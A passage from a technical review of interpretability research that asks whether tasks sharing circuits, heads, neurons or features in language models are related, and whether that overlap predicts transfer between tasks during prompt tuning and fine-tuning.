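Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. With only the numerals circuit intact, the model scored 114% of its normal performance on the months task. A score above 100% is possible because some of the missing heads had been hindering the task. With only the months circuit intact, the model scored 44% on the numerals task. The Jaccard index doesn't show this asymmetry because it gives a single value for each pair of circuits.

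In Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, the researchers found a sequence detector and a successor head that behave like those in GPT-2 small. They then switched off all the heads in one sequence circuit at a time, about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024, and tested the model on two-digit additions and subtractions that it could normally do. It failed on 92 to 100% of them, depending on the circuit, compared with 20 to 33% with 100 random heads switched off. Counting and arithmetic may well share heads, but random heads are a weak control because a sequence circuit may include heads that the model needs for any text.

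### Overlap without transfer

Sharing many units doesn't guarantee that one task's circuit can do another task. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to do ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. Each unit in their study is a single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward module, which is much finer than a head. For each operation, they trained a mask that selects which units to keep, with penalties for changing the model's output and for keeping too many units. They set each of the other units to a fixed average value.

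Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Some of this overlap could be due to chance, because the circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of all units, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends, and shifting it (moving the first symbol to the end) form the closest group of three, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42, which is more overlap than chance can explain.

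But these three circuits were poor at each other's tasks. The model reversed 27% of strings correctly with only the swap circuit intact, and swapped the ends correctly 1% of the time with only the reverse circuit intact. By comparison, the circuit for repeating a string twice was 90% accurate at copying a string once.

The method may be partly responsible for these failures. Wang and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with an average removes what varies between examples but keeps what is constant. For each circuit, Mondorf and colleagues computed the averages from examples of that circuit's operation, all of which name the operation. The units fixed at these averages may therefore still carry the instruction to swap when the swap circuit is given a prompt that says "reverse".

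The copy circuit's results fit this explanation. On swap prompts, its agreement with the full model was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, so the circuit was probably still copying.

Combining circuits sometimes produced an ability that neither had alone. The repeat and reverse circuits both failed at copying a string and then adding its last symbol again, but their union got this right 78% of the time. A set of units can do different things depending on which other units are active, and counting shared units doesn't measure this.

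### Different heads in the same role

Conversely, two tasks can share a step but use different heads to carry it out, as happens in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues identified the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task, story and colour. The two lists share five heads in GPT2-Large, a Jaccard index of 0.33, and none in GPT2-XL.

The researchers then checked what GPT2-XL's top ten heads for the story task do on the colour task. Four act as mover heads on both tasks and one acts as a negative mover on both, although none of these five made the top ten for the colour task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same answer, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. The strict cut-off may also lower the measured overlap, because the top ten are less than 1% of GPT2-XL's 1,200 heads and a mover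 head that ranks eleventh on one task would count as unshared. The analysis was preliminary and covered only the last step of the circuit, so the earlier steps may still share heads.

Small models also have backup heads. Wang and colleagues found mover heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name only when the regular mover heads are switched off. Lan and colleagues found that removing the successor head cut performance on the numerals task by 35% when they kept only the numerals circuit, but by 9% in the full model. Which heads appear important, and therefore how much two tasks appear to overlap, depends partly on what else the researcher has switched off.

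One alternative is to compare the roles that attention heads play in each task. To identify mover heads, which copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues measure how often a name is among a head's five strongest outputs when the head attends to that name. Their three main mover heads score above 95%, compared with below 20% for an average head. But roles can be too broad to separate tasks. Mover heads also help GPT2-Medium name capital cities, so by this measure any two tasks that end by copying an answer would look related.

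*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relation tasks returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core of heads that also affected other kinds of relation. The paper argues that whether heads' effects carry over to other relations matters more than whether the sets are identical.

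We should compare the roles of heads to find out whether a model solves two tasks in the same way, but whether the tasks use the same individual heads matters more for predicting if training on one will disturb the other. Changing the weights of one mover head doesn't change the weights of the others, so the story and colour tasks in GPT2-XL could use the same method and still be fairly independent under training.

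Even when two tasks use the same head, it may produce different output for each. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. But one shared head produces words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Yang and colleagues also copied the heads' activations into prompts that gave no indication of the task. Activations from the same task raised accuracy, even when they came from a different style of prompt, but activations from a related task did not have the same effect.

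A list of shared heads also leaves out how strong each head's output is. Yang and colleagues found that these heads had stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that the model was more likely to solve an arithmetic problem written in words when it made more use of the circuit it uses for problems written in digits. This held only when the researchers had identified the circuit on problems that the model could solve.

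## Does overlap tell related tasks from unrelated ones?

Overlap can separate related tasks from unrelated ones if the units are small and each task selects few of them. Overlap in attention heads or whole MLP blocks is a poor guide, because tasks with nothing obvious in common often share many of these components. The studies of attention heads compared only a few tasks, most of which were chosen for their similarity, so they could not show whether overlap distinguishes related tasks from unrelated ones. Three later studies compare a wider range of tasks, and their results at first seem to conflict.

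### Sets of components

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the story task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The two ARC tasks are closely related, while addition has little in common with either. Each task's set contains the units whose EAP-IG scores were in the top 10% on at least half of that task's examples.

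When the units were components, the sets for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The two ARC tasks overlapped most, with an index between 0.76 and 0.96 depending on the model. But in the two Gemma 2 models, every pair of tasks had an index of at least 0.62, and in one case the logic and story tasks had identical sets.

To find out whether a set matters to its own task in particular, Li and Subramani set its units to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task A loses when the researcher removes task B's set, the specificity gap for task A is

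$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The gap is large when a task depends on its own set much more than on the other five. For components, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. Removing another task's components did about as much harm as removing the task's own. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

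The size of the sets may partly explain these small gaps. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical EAP-IG set includes about 22 of them. Zeroing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, whichever task they were selected for, which leaves little room for a gap. With relevance patching, which selects only about 8 blocks, the gap in this model is 13.1 points. In the two Llama models, however, the gap is about 1 point or less with both methods.

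The overlap figures need a similar correction. Two random choices of 22 blocks out of 26 would have an average index of about 0.73, so the high overlap in Gemma mostly reflects every task selecting nearly all the MLP blocks. Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because it has 28 blocks and 672 heads. According to Li and Subramani's counts, an average set in Llama has about 20 blocks and 38 heads. Random sets of that make-up would share about 14 blocks and 2 heads, for an index of about 0.17. The real sets share about 30 components, for an index of about 0.35. At least a dozen of these must be heads, because the sets don't contain enough blocks to account for them all. Even after the correction, tasks with no close connection share several times as many heads as expected by chance.

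The components that two tasks don't share might still be specific to one of them. Li and Subramani tested this using stricter sets that kept only the components selected for every example. For each pair of sets, they removed the shared components and the exclusive components separately. Only addition had a clearly specific part. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing a task's exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as that task.

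### Sets of neurons

Neurons gave nearly the opposite result. The average specificity gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching. Neuron overlap picked out the one obviously related pair, the two ARC tasks, which had an index between 0.35 and 0.56. No other pair exceeded 0.19 in any model.

The low overlaps are still higher than chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the set for addition has 851 neurons and shares an average of 25 with each of the other sets. Random sets of these sizes would share about 9.

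The drawback is that few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next. A median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example belong to the task's set, compared with 3.9% of the selected neurons. A task's neuron set therefore describes what most of its examples share, which may not include the step that produces the answer. For example, Li and Subramani could remove the story task's whole neuron set without lowering the model's accuracy on that task.

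Li and Subramani found that sets of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as sets of neurons, although we might expect features to recur more often because each is supposed to represent something more general. They used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 entries at each of the model's 26 layers, and kept each autoencoder's reconstruction error in the activations so that inserting the autoencoders did not change the model's outputs. The feature sets were about ten times smaller than the neuron sets, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. The gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components in the same model.

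Features recurred somewhat more often than neurons. On average, 17.3% of the features selected for an example belonged to the task's set, compared with 9.4% of the neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Larger dictionaries of about 65,000 entries did not raise the share further on the three tasks tested. These results come from one small model and one family of autoencoders, but they give no reason to think that features solve the problem.

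The feature results also help explain what happened on the story task. Removing its set of 256 features left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead removed the top features for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, a drop in probability by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the story's template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. Two tasks that select answers in the same way but use different templates could therefore look unrelated.

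### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues have the strongest evidence that neuron overlap can group related tasks. They assigned 46 tasks to four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks involve, for example, predicting whether an object will float, and the social tasks involve inferring what a person feels, wants or believes.

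The Jaccard index averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains. Each of the six models showed this difference. The researchers also grouped the tasks by overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match, and random grouping scores about 0).

The researchers then tested whether the shared neurons matter. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on another, and replaced those neurons' activations with those from an alternative version of the second task's question. They never tested a task on its own neurons, where an effect would be expected. The intervention lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

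| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

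The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Formal reasoning also strongly influences the averages, because its 20 tasks supply about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain averages would be 11.4% for overlap and 19.1 points for lost accuracy. The pattern would still be clear, but weaker than the headline figures suggest.

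The 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times what uniform chance would give. In a model with two million neurons, two sets of 2,000 with this index share more than 100 neurons, compared with about 2 for random sets. Tasks in different domains therefore do use some of the same neurons, and the difference between 12.9% and 3.0% is what separates the domains.

To test whether shared vocabulary could explain the grouping, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. GPT-2's overlaps separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, so if shared vocabulary explained the grouping, GPT-2's overlaps should have separated the three kinds of reasoning too. They also report that neuron overlap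 still carried information about the domains after they controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

The GPT-2 result suggests that reasoning produces the groups, but it doesn't rule out vocabulary. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the other models, and attribution scores may be mostly noise when a model can't do the task. That noise could hide groups produced by vocabulary as easily as those produced by reasoning. The direct control is better evidence, but tasks in the same domain share more than vocabulary. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a question. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that promotes digits could be important to all the arithmetic and code tasks that have numbers as answers, of which there are many.

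### Grammar compared with reasoning and knowledge

Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found a much weaker one. They compared formal linguistic tasks, which test the form of language, with functional ones, which test what people use language for. The formal tasks cover subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context, names of categories, and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks include the story and colour tasks, remembering which object is in which box, naming a year later than a given year, and recalling capital cities.

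The overlap here is between sets of connections between components, with each task's set just large enough to preserve 85% of the model's performance. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Nearly all pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but grouping the tasks by overlap did not separate formal tasks from functional ones.

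Narrower relationships were easier to see. The index was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. It averaged 0.27 among the story, colour and box tasks, which all require the model to track a described situation.

Some of the other figures are lower because the sets differ in size. The set for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of the model's connections, on average, and the set for the colour task contains 3.00%. Even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one, their index would be only 0.24.

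The functional tasks are written in English, so they might overlap with the formal ones because the model has to process the grammar of the question. Hanna and colleagues checked this with symbolic arithmetic and with repeating the last of four random tokens, two tasks that contain no sentences. The average index between these tasks and the formal ones was still 0.09, so shared grammatical processing explains little of the overlap.

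Hanna and colleagues found that almost all the connections that appear in every task's set link one MLP block to another, although the models have far more attention heads than MLP blocks. Every MLP block appears in every set, and the shared connections run through the whole depth of the model, so tasks share more than the early layers, where the model might do general reading of the text. The researchers call this shared network an MLP backbone and conclude that it contributes more to the overlap than anything else.

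The backbone's contribution is less certain. Excluding it cut every set to half its size or less, but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile. If every set had contained all the excluded connections, any two sets would have shared at least half of their connections, giving an index of at least 1/3 before the exclusion. The exclusion may have also removed connections between MLP blocks that only some tasks use. In any case, the same pairs overlapped most before and after the exclusion, so the backbone doesn't explain why formal tasks didn't stand out.

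The formal tasks did stand out when Hanna and colleagues tested how well one task's connections supported another task. They kept the first task's connections intact, corrupted all the others, and measured how much of the model's performance on the second task remained. The median was 11% when both tasks were formal and 14% when both were functional, but only 1% or 5% for mixed pairs, depending on which kind of task the connections came from. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks together.

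One possible reason is that the Jaccard index weights every connection equally. Two formal tasks may share a few connections that matter a great deal, while a formal and a functional task share a similar number that matter less. But a set of connections that preserves 11% of another task's performance preserves too little to be useful for that task, so this is evidence of a modest similarity between formal tasks.

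### Why the three studies disagree

The table sets out the main overlaps, with the values that uniform chance would give for sets of the same sizes.

| Study and units | Share of units in a set | Expected by chance | More related tasks | Less related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, components | about 8–10% | about 0.05 | 0.76–0.96 (two ARC tasks) | 0.56 (average of all pairs) |
| Li and Subramani, neurons | up to about 3% | below 0.01 | 0.35–0.56 (two ARC tasks) | at most 0.19 |
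| Han and colleagues, neurons | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.129 (same domain) | 0.030 (different domains) |
| Hanna and colleagues, connections | about 0.7–3% | 0.004–0.015 | 0.15 (two formal tasks) | 0.11 (one formal, one functional) |

Much of the difference between components and neurons comes from their size, since one MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. Han and colleagues found that their four domains mostly use neurons in the same middle-to-late layers, though language also uses some early ones. Within those layers, the domains largely use different neurons. Counting whole MLP blocks would probably have made the domains look much the same. The 78% overlap between the story and colour tasks counts only attention heads, so it avoids this problem, but a head can also carry different information for different tasks.

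Smaller units don't always help, however. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with the individual numbers in the output vector of a head or an MLP block, which they call "neurons", and found low overlap between nearly all tasks and no clear formal group. The other two studies used the MLP block's hidden neurons. Each number in the block's output combines contributions from all of these, so it is less likely to be specific to one kind of task.

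The rule for selecting units matters too. Hanna and colleagues require sets that can do the task when the rest of the model is corrupted, so each set must contain a complete route from the input to the answer, including any general processing along the way. Han and colleagues keep only the neurons with the largest helpful effects, which include general processing only if it ranks near the top. Their method is therefore better suited than Hanna and colleagues' to finding what distinguishes tasks, but less suited to describing everything a task depends on. The scoring method also affects overlap. Switching from EAP-IG to relevance patching lowers Li and Subramani's average overlap between components from 0.56 to about 0.38.

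The choice of tasks explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than we might expect. All five formal tasks that Hanna and colleagues use have close counterparts among the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues use, yet language tasks stand out clearly only in Han and colleagues' results. The other three language tasks are versions of one another that test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Pairs among these three make up only 3 of the domain's 28 pairs, but if each had an overlap of 50%, they would account for more than half of the 9.9% average. The other 25 pairs would then average about 5%, still well above the 1.0% overlap with other domains.

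Near-copies are a wider problem for this kind of test. The two ARC tasks come from one collection, the two capital-city tasks ask for the same facts in opposite directions, and several arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use digits or words. Overlap identifies such pairs easily, but so does reading the prompts. The more useful cases are tasks that seem different but share a method, or seem alike but use different methods. The evidence for those is mainly the difference between domains in Han and colleagues' study, and an average difference between groups does not guarantee that overlap will classify a single pair correctly.

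Han and colleagues also studied much larger models. Li and Subramani suggest that a large model may have enough capacity for each task to use a distinct set of components that is stable across examples. No one has run the three methods on the same tasks at both scales, so model size remains a possible explanation.

### What a shared core might mean

In Li and Subramani's study, 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B appear in the sets for all six tasks. If we picked each task's MLP blocks at random, we would expect only about 3 to appear in all six sets. The smallest sets contain about 16 MLP blocks, so 14 is close to the maximum.

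This core could mean that the method lacks specificity. If every task needs certain blocks to put tokens into a usable form, a method that identifies necessary parts will include those blocks for any task. Li and Subramani raise this objection against earlier studies that took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm.

The core could also reflect real reuse. A model that learns to find relevant items in a prompt, or to link a name to its properties, can apply the same operation to many kinds of problem. Li and Subramani point out that such reuse may help models generalise, and may be why they can learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. On this view, researchers should study the core for its own sake and not expect each task to have a separate circuit.

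The three heads fit both accounts. One is an attention sink, which may do nothing useful for any particular task. Another, in layer 15, looks more like a reusable operation. From the last position in the prompt, it directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% to the names in stories. The third divides its attention between the opening token and the rest of the prompt, with extra weight on the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These attention patterns come from only 16 prompts per task and don't show what information the heads pass on.

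For the 14 MLP blocks, the most direct test is whether different tasks use the same neurons inside them. The low overlap between neuron sets suggests that they mostly don't, so the size of the blocks explains why tasks share them better than a common operation does. But some neurons are shared more often than expected by chance, even between distant domains. These neurons could carry out general operations or be polysemantic, and a count of shared neurons cannot distinguish the two.

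Some units appear in every task's set. Whether they perform a general operation or merely keep the model running matters less for ranking tasks by how related they are, because they raise all the overlaps and so can't help identify the closest pair. Removing this shared core from the comparison is reasonable for that purpose. It would be a mistake when estimating the total effect of fine-tuning, because training that altered the core could change the model's performance on every task.

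## Does overlap predict how well training on one task carries over to another?

Tasks that activate more of the same neurons tend to transfer better to each other. But the correlation is moderate, and in the largest models tested it is no stronger than we would expect if overlap reflected only each task's general type. Most of the evidence comes from methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

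### Transfer between soft prompts

*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported an early test on two families of language models, RoBERTa and T5. It used prompt tuning, which places trainable vectors (a soft prompt) in front of the input and adjusts only those vectors. Soft prompts were trained for 17 tasks: six in sentiment analysis, three in natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and two each in ethical judgement, paraphrase detection, question answering and summarisation. RoBERTa fills in only a single word, so it could not do the question answering and summarisation tasks, which left it with 13.

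The researchers measured transfer by using one task's soft prompt unchanged on a second task and comparing its score with that of a prompt trained for the second task. Prompts usually worked well on tasks of the same type, but on other types they often did no better than random vectors.

To measure overlap, they gave the model a soft prompt with no sentence after it. They then recorded which neurons in the top three layers had positive activations at the position where the model writes its answer. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active neurons for two prompts, the overlap is

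$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

which is the cosine similarity of two lists of ones and zeros. In RoBERTa-Large, the average was 39% for two prompts trained on the same task from different random starting points, 28% for different tasks of the same type, and 21% for tasks of different types.

For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source tasks by overlap and by transfer, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They did the same for several measures of similarity between the prompt vectors. The table compares overlap with the best of these, the average cosine similarity between the two prompts' vectors.

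| Model | Correlation using neuron overlap | Correlation using prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| T5-Small | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| T5-Base | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| T5-XXL | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Overlap has a higher average correlation than prompt vectors in every model, but its lead shrinks as the models get larger. In the largest model of each family, overlap leads only because of the sentiment analysis tasks. On RoBERTa-Large's six sentiment tasks, the average correlation is 0.71 for overlap and 0.38 for prompt vectors. On its other seven tasks, the average is 0.32 for overlap and 0.50 for prompt vectors. Without the sentiment tasks, prompt vectors also lead in T5-XXL, by 0.39 to 0.34.

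Su and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can produce similar behaviour through different neurons. GPT2-XL similarly used different top-ranked heads for the story and colour tasks. To reduce this problem in T5-XXL, Su and colleagues trained three prompts per task and counted only the neurons that all three activated, which raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.46.

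These results show that a prompt which produces the right behaviour on one task may also produce it on another. They are not evidence about weight changes, because the model stayed frozen throughout. For the same reason, training on the first task could not have damaged performance on the second.

The researchers also needed a trained prompt for each task to calculate the overlap, so it could not predict transfer before those prompts were trained. Once they had the prompts, they could measure transfer directly. In a separate experiment, they started training on each task from another task's prompt, which they chose by measured transfer rather than overlap.

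### Counting only the neurons that predict the answer

Several of the same researchers later tried to remove neurons that have little to do with the task. In Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, the units of interest are skill neurons, whose activations predict the correct label. (This is a different team from the one that introduced path patching.) The method for a task with two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, has four steps:

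1. Train a soft prompt, run the training examples through the model, and record a neuron's average activation at one of the prompt's vectors.
2. Use the neuron as a classifier on separate examples. An activation above the average counts as a prediction of "positive", and one below it as "negative".
3. If the accuracy is below 50%, reverse the predictions, since a neuron that falls silent on positive reviews is just as informative.
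4. Take the neuron's accuracy at its best position in the prompt, and average this over five separately trained prompts.

The neurons with the highest accuracy are called skill neurons. In RoBERTa-Base, the best single neuron classified IMDB film reviews with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the full model with a trained prompt. Adding random noise to a task's skill neurons lowered accuracy far more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons, so the model depends on at least some of them.

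Wang and colleagues then recalculated overlap using only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task. Across seven tasks, the average correlation with transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

Filtering probably helps because it removes many neurons whose activations don't distinguish the task's labels. Some of these are general-purpose neurons, and others are active only because of a prompt's random starting point. The starting point may matter a lot, given that two prompts for the same task had an overlap of only 39% in RoBERTa-Large. Unlike the unfiltered measure, the filter requires labelled examples of the target task.

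The size of the improvement is uncertain because, with seven tasks, only six others can be ranked for each target. Swapping the first and third tasks in a ranking of six lowers a perfect correlation to 0.77.

It may be possible to find skill neurons without training a prompt. When the researchers used random vectors instead, the best neurons classified the film reviews in SST-2, another sentiment dataset, with 78% accuracy. In a model with random weights, the best neurons reached 53%, so pretraining had already created most of the signal. But the correlation of 0.71 comes from overlap between trained prompts, and the experiment doesn't show how well overlap measured without training would predict transfer.

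### How much does the type of task explain?

Suppose a measure can tell which source tasks are the same type as the target but knows nothing else about them. Suppose also that tasks of the same type always transfer better than the rest. If $m$ of the $n$ source tasks are the same type as the target and $k = n - m$ are not, and the measure orders the tasks randomly within each group, the expected correlation is

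$$1 - \frac{m(m^2-1) + k(k^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For a sentiment task in RoBERTa, five of the other twelve tasks are the same type, and the formula gives 0.73. For an ethical judgement task, only one other task is the same type, and the formula gives 0.23. The average over all targets is 0.51 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for T5.

Su and colleagues report correlations of 0.50 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.37 for T5-XXL, so sorting the tasks by type could have predicted transfer about as well as neuron overlap did. Overlap did better in the smaller models. For the seven tasks in the skill-neuron study, the formula gives 0.54, close to the unfiltered correlation of 0.53 and well below the filtered one of 0.71. The filtered measure therefore seems to capture something beyond task type, although the evidence comes from one small model.

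These benchmarks are approximate because some prompts transfer between types, which makes type alone a worse predictor of transfer than the formula assumes. The matching average means that the correlations in the largest models are not good evidence that overlap reflects anything more than a division into types, although overlap may still contain other information.

A division into types also doesn't show that tasks share a skill, because tasks of the same type often have other things in common. In the 17-task study, most of the sentiment tasks use the answers "positive" and "negative", the inference tasks use "yes" and "no", and the paraphrase tasks use "true" and "false". The researchers measured overlap at the position where the model writes its answer, so the overlap could reflect shared answers rather than shared processing.

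In RoBERTa-Base, Su and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing all the answers with numbers. Transfer between different types of task generally did not improve, which suggests that mismatched answer words were not the main obstacle. They checked only the effect on transfer, so shared answers could still have raised the overlap within each type.

Wang and colleagues controlled for answers more thoroughly. All seven of their tasks use the answers "positive" and "negative", plus "neutral" for tasks with three labels, so differences in answer words can't explain the separation between task types. They also trained prompts with random answer words and found that the ranking of neurons barely changed (average correlation 0.87). The top neuron for SST-2 did not appear to respond to emotional words, and the words that activated it most strongly included "starters" and "village".

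Shared subject matter is harder to rule out. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews. The two topic-classification tasks originally had 4 and 14 labels, but the researchers kept only business and sport from the first and companies and athletes from the second. Like the two ARC tasks, the tasks in each pair are too similar to test whether overlap can identify a less obvious relationship.

### Training only selected neurons

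Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, trained the weights of Llama-2-7B in a study of six classification tasks and six text-generation tasks. They scored neurons using a form of attribution patching to estimate how much the loss would change, in either direction, if a neuron were set to zero. The method uses no contrasting input, so general-purpose neurons can score highly on every task. Training only the top 10% of neurons on each classification task raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 83.2%, while training the same number of random neurons raised it to 54.8%.

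In the transfer experiment, the researchers trained on three tasks together and tested on three others. The table gives results for training the top 10% of neurons. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the combined neurons of the training tasks and those of the test tasks. Scores are accuracy for classification and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, for generation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Overlap | Score before training | Score after training |
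|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Classification | 20.8% | 52.4 | 80.7 |
| Generation | Classification | 11.8% | 52.4 | 78.4 |
| Generation | Generation | 21.6% | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Classification | Generation | 12.9% | 15.3 | about the same |

Overlap predicts these results poorly. Training on generation tasks improved classification almost as much as training on other classification tasks did, with little more than half the overlap. Overlap was slightly higher from classification to generation than from generation to classification, yet training on classification tasks did not improve generation. Leng and Xiong suggest that generation is harder because the model has to produce a whole text rather than one label. An index that gives the same value in both directions can't reflect this difference in transfer.

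The lower overlaps may also be close to chance. Each side combines the neurons of three tasks. If the six sets were independent random selections of 10% of neurons, each combined set would contain 27% of all neurons and the expected index would be 0.16. If the three sets on each side were identical but the two sides were still independent, the expected index would be 0.05. The real chance value is probably between 0.05 and 0.16.

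As the researchers trained a larger share of the neurons, from 10% up to all of them, overlap and transfer both increased in the three combinations where transfer occurred. This is weak evidence for a link, because overlap has to reach 100% when every neuron is selected. They therefore ran a better test, keeping the number of trained neurons fixed and varying the share that belonged to the test tasks' set. With 10% of neurons trained, raising this share from 10% to 100% increased transfer between classification tasks from 80.2 to 82.2. Transfer between generation tasks rose from 31.6 to 33.1, and transfer from generation to classification from 78.2 to 79.5.

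This test holds the tasks constant, so shared format or subject matter can't explain the increase. It probably occurs because training affects a task more when it changes neurons that the task uses. But the effect is small, at 2 points out of a total gain of nearly 30 for classification. Because the researchers chose the neurons, the test also doesn't show that overlap can identify which tasks will transfer, or which neurons ordinary fine-tuning would change.

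One result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. At the lowest overlap setting, nine tenths of the trained neurons came from outside the test tasks' set, so the selection was nearly random. The model still scored 80.2 on three classification tasks it had not trained on. In the earlier experiment, training random neurons directly on those three tasks gave an average of 54.3.

Leng and Xiong also fine-tuned six full models, one per training task, and compared the weights of the neurons selected for the training task with those of the neurons selected for a test task. Across the six models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.83 with performance on the test task. Three of the models had trained on classification and three on generation. A measure that separated these two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would have an expected correlation of 0.77,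 so the result may reflect only whether the training task was classification or generation. They also measured the similarity after training, so it could not have been used to predict performance beforehand.

Restricting training to one task's neurons may still preserve performance on other tasks. When Llama-2-7B learned eight tasks in sequence, its final average accuracy was 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.0% when each stage trained only the current task's neurons. Training a separate model for each task gave 84.5%. The comparison didn't include random sets of neurons of the same size, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. O-LoRA, a method that keeps the weight updates for different tasks at right angles to each other, reached 71.6% without selecting neurons.

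### Neuron overlap between languages

Languages offer a different test, because the task can stay the same while the language changes. Xu and colleagues used neuron overlap to choose a bridge language for word translation from six European languages. They looked at the neurons shared by the source and target languages, and chose the bridge whose own neurons had activity most closely related to that of the shared ones. From Arabic to Hebrew, for example, Llama-3-8B translated 47.0% of words correctly without a bridge, and 64.5% when the prompt told it to go through English.

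In 12 of the 15 language pairs, English was neither the source nor the target, so it could serve as the bridge. The table shows the average accuracy gain across these 12 pairs, in percentage points, for three ways of choosing the bridge.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' overlap measure | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Highest Jaccard index with source and target | 8.4 | 2.4 |
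| Always English | 8.9 | 5.0 |

In both models, the plain Jaccard index did worse than always choosing English. The researchers' own measure did better than that baseline in Llama but worse in Mistral. In Llama, it chose English for nine of the twelve pairs, so its whole advantage came from the other three, all of which had Indonesian as the source.

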